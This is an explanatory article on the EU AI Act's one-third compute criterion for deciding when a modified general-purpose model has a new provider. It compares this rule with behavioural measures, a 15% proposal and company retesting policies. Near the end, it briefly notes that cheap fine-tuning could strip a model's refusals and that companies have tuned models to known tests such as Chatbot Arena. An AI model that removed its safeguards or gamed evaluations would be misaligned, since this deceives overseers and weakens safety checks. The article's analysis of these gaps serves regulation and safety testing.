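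Other companies become providers if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third line is an "indicative criterion" of such a change, so a company above it is likely but not certain to become a provider. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

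### Working out the line

If a company modifying a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original training used, the European Commission sets the cutoff for the modification's compute at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The costs below use the same price per operation as the Llama 2-70B example in the previous section.

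| Original training compute | Known to the modifier? | Line for the modification | Share of the original | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | 6.7 × 10^24 | 33% | $9 million |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | no | 3.3 × 10^24 | 17% | $5 million |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | yes | 3.0 × 10^24 | 33% | $4 million |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | no | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% | $46,000 |

The line is almost always lower when the original model's compute is unknown, because a model usually has to exceed a threshold before the fallback for that threshold applies. The effect is largest for models just below 10^25 FLOP. In the last two rows, the line for the same model is 90 times lower if its developer keeps the compute figure secret.

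Epoch AI's tenfold range for GPT-5's training compute would put the one-third threshold between 6.7 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate within 30%, so this range is probably too wide, and the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply. Even if the estimates for the original model and the modification both meet that standard, a reported ratio of one third could mean a true ratio anywhere from 18% to 62%.

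The result also depends on which compute counts. When assessing systemic risk, a company that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or to run failed experiments.

### The same training in different hands

Suppose the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP shares the weights with another company. Both continue the training with the same data and program, using another 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, and end up with identical files. The developer has updated its existing model, but the other company has used 40% of the original compute, so the European Commission would normally consider it the provider of a modified model. That company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties for systemic risk.

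The result would still be the developer's old model if a contractor did this training on the developer's behalf, but if a customer did it through the developer's API, whether it is still the old model might depend on who controls the weights.

If the original model is smaller, the stricter outcome can fall on its developer instead. Adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. The original developer has to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle, so if it did this training itself, it would take on the heavier duties for its old model. Another company doing the same training would have used only 22% of the original compute. By the one-third criterion alone, it wouldn't be a provider, though the Commission could still find that it had changed the model significantly.

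These outcomes make more sense as a way of assigning responsibility than as a way of telling models apart. The original provider of a model with systemic risk must already keep assessing it for as long as the model exists. The Commission argues that this provider can't reasonably foresee how a large modification by someone else will change the risk, so the modifier has to assess it. For models without systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification and the data used for it.

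### Why a fraction of the original

The European Commission chose a relative line so that large and small networks would get equal treatment. Its approximation for the training compute of many language models is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training the same network on D′ further tokens costs about 6 · P · D′, so the ratio of the two amounts is D′/D. The number of weights cancels out. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the line is at 5 trillion further tokens, whatever the size of the network.

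A fixed threshold doesn't have this property. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the spring 2025 draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That would have allowed 500 billion tokens of further training on a network with 1 billion weights, but only 1 billion tokens on a network with 500 billion weights. For an original model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the final threshold is more than 2,000 times higher than the draft's. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the final text explicitly states that the threshold never applies to the original provider.

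The Commission offers no experiments to support the one-third threshold, only its expectation that so much training will change a model significantly. It also concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today. The extra training behind Olmo 3.1 Think fell well short of it, as did the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey. The Commission also doesn't explain how to treat a chain of modifications. If two companies in turn each add 20% more training, neither reaches the threshold, though together they have added more than a third.

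The guidelines appear unchanged since July 2025. In May 2026 the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still showed the original publication date and no revision. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 18 July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note lists a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities. Raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, would automatically raise its one-third fallback line to 3.3 × 10^25.

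Enforcement has begun. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider measuring the change directly. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it represents their own views, not the Commission's.

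Their preferred method gives the original and the modified model a level in each of four cognitive domains, based on how well they do on tasks of increasing difficulty, and then adds up the absolute differences in level. Suppose the original has levels of 3, 4, 3 and 2, and an update raises them to 3.5, 4, 4 and 2. The distance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A second update to 4, 4.5, 4 and 2 increases the distance from the original to 2.5. The largest change in any one domain is 1 after both updates, so a rule based on that figure would miss the second update. Adding the differences captures gradual change, as long as later updates don't reverse earlier ones.

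The other direct method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the figure for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right and are always fully confident, it is

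0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653

If they give the same answer to 90% of the questions, κ is 0.71, even though their scores are identical.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a modified model as new when κ falls below a fixed threshold. This works poorly for models that are unsure of their answers. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 80% on every question and divide the rest evenly among the other three. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself would be 0.653, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so κ would be 0 and any positive threshold would classify the copy as a new model. Real models are more confident on some questions than others, so κ between a model and its copy will usually be above zero, but a sensible threshold would have to take that value into account.

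The two methods can disagree. A modified model may give different answers while its level of ability stays the same, or it may answer every easier question as before and improve only on the hardest ones. Pacchiardi and his co-authors favour the ability levels because general-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks, and the same tests could also help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Neither method fully captures a change in a model's tendencies, such as starting to help with dangerous requests.

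Since direct testing takes effort, they also consider predicting the change in ability from facts about the modification, such as its compute, cost, or amount and variety of data. They propose experiments that would vary one kind of modification, measure the change each time and check which facts predict it. For example, researchers could store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test each copy. They did not run these experiments. The one-third rule is a prediction of this kind, and the Commission adopted it without published evidence from such a test.

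Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold for any of these measures. Some difference is inevitable because a model's answers vary by chance, but the researchers see no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one. Regulators would have to choose a threshold, preferably with data on how many modified models each option would affect.

### The case for 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning toward a model's training compute once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one step or several. Their proposal addressed a gap in a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward that total. A developer could have stopped just below the threshold and finished the work as "fine-tuning".

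The figure comes from data on pre-training, not from fine-tuning experiments. In those data, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2% to be confident of a real improvement. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), the necessary increase in compute is

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the EU's extra third would reduce the loss by about 4.2%.

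This shows how much extra pre-training produces a detectable improvement, but a detectable improvement may not be important. If better tests halved the random variation, a fall of 1% would be enough and the threshold would drop to about 7%, though the models would be no more dangerous. The formula also assumes that fine-tuning works like more pre-training, but a company that trains on a narrow set of examples is often trying to change something that barely affects average loss.

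In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have used a fixed amount of compute instead of a fraction. Fine-tuning a model already above the state's threshold would have created a new regulated model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute minimum is 30% of the compute for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the EU's one-third, but it is a smaller share for larger models.

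### When developers test their own models again

The European Commission expects a model's original developer to assess it continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It does not specify the interval or how much a model must change before the developer repeats its safety tests, and the one-third rule does not cover this either. Companies have written their own rules for when to retest.

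Early company safety frameworks set numerical thresholds for retesting models. OpenAI's draft *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for post-training because it could not measure the effect precisely.

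Anthropic's two triggers were about equally strict at the growth rates of the time. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold and quadruples in ln(4)/ln(12) of a year, or about 6.7 months.

Later policies rely more on judgment. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers each new frontier model, and updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires another assessment if an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 centers on Risk Reports, which the company committed to publishing every three to six months. The company must also discuss any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those in the latest report.

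Such rules can cover an important change that took little compute, which a compute multiple would miss. But a company has to test an update to know whether it brought large gains, so the rules depend on quick routine tests that outsiders rarely see. The words "significantly" and "materially" also leave the decision to the company that wants to release the model.

### Compute, behaviour or time

The main problem for any compute threshold is that fine-tuning can change a model substantially with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one method drastically improved a model's performance on various tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. For an original model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is at most 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of the EU's threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing a skill or knowledge from a model is much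 easier than adding it. If the same is true of trained safeguards, a company could remove a model's refusals with far less than one third of the original training compute.

The regulator accepts this weakness mostly for practical reasons. A company can calculate compute before it starts training, without access to secret tests. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the related 10^23 FLOP criterion as fairly easy for companies to check. A behavioural test would require every company that modifies a model to test both the original and the modified version, including the many companies that make only trivial changes. Companies could also tune their models to a known test, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

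Elapsed time is even easier to check, and it catches a long series of small updates that each fall below a compute threshold. It suits a developer that keeps working on the same model, but not a company that modifies a model once and sells it. A fixed interval also allows more change between tests when progress speeds up, which is when testing matters most.

The compute threshold is reasonable for documentation and copyright, because a modification that large will usually involve a lot of new data, but it is a much weaker test of danger. For models with systemic risk, a short test of dangerous abilities and safeguards after any modification intended for wide release would catch changes that use too little compute to meet the one-third threshold. The Commission could add such a test, since its compute criterion is only indicative of whether the model has changed significantly. It would still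 have to decide how large a change in the test results is significant.
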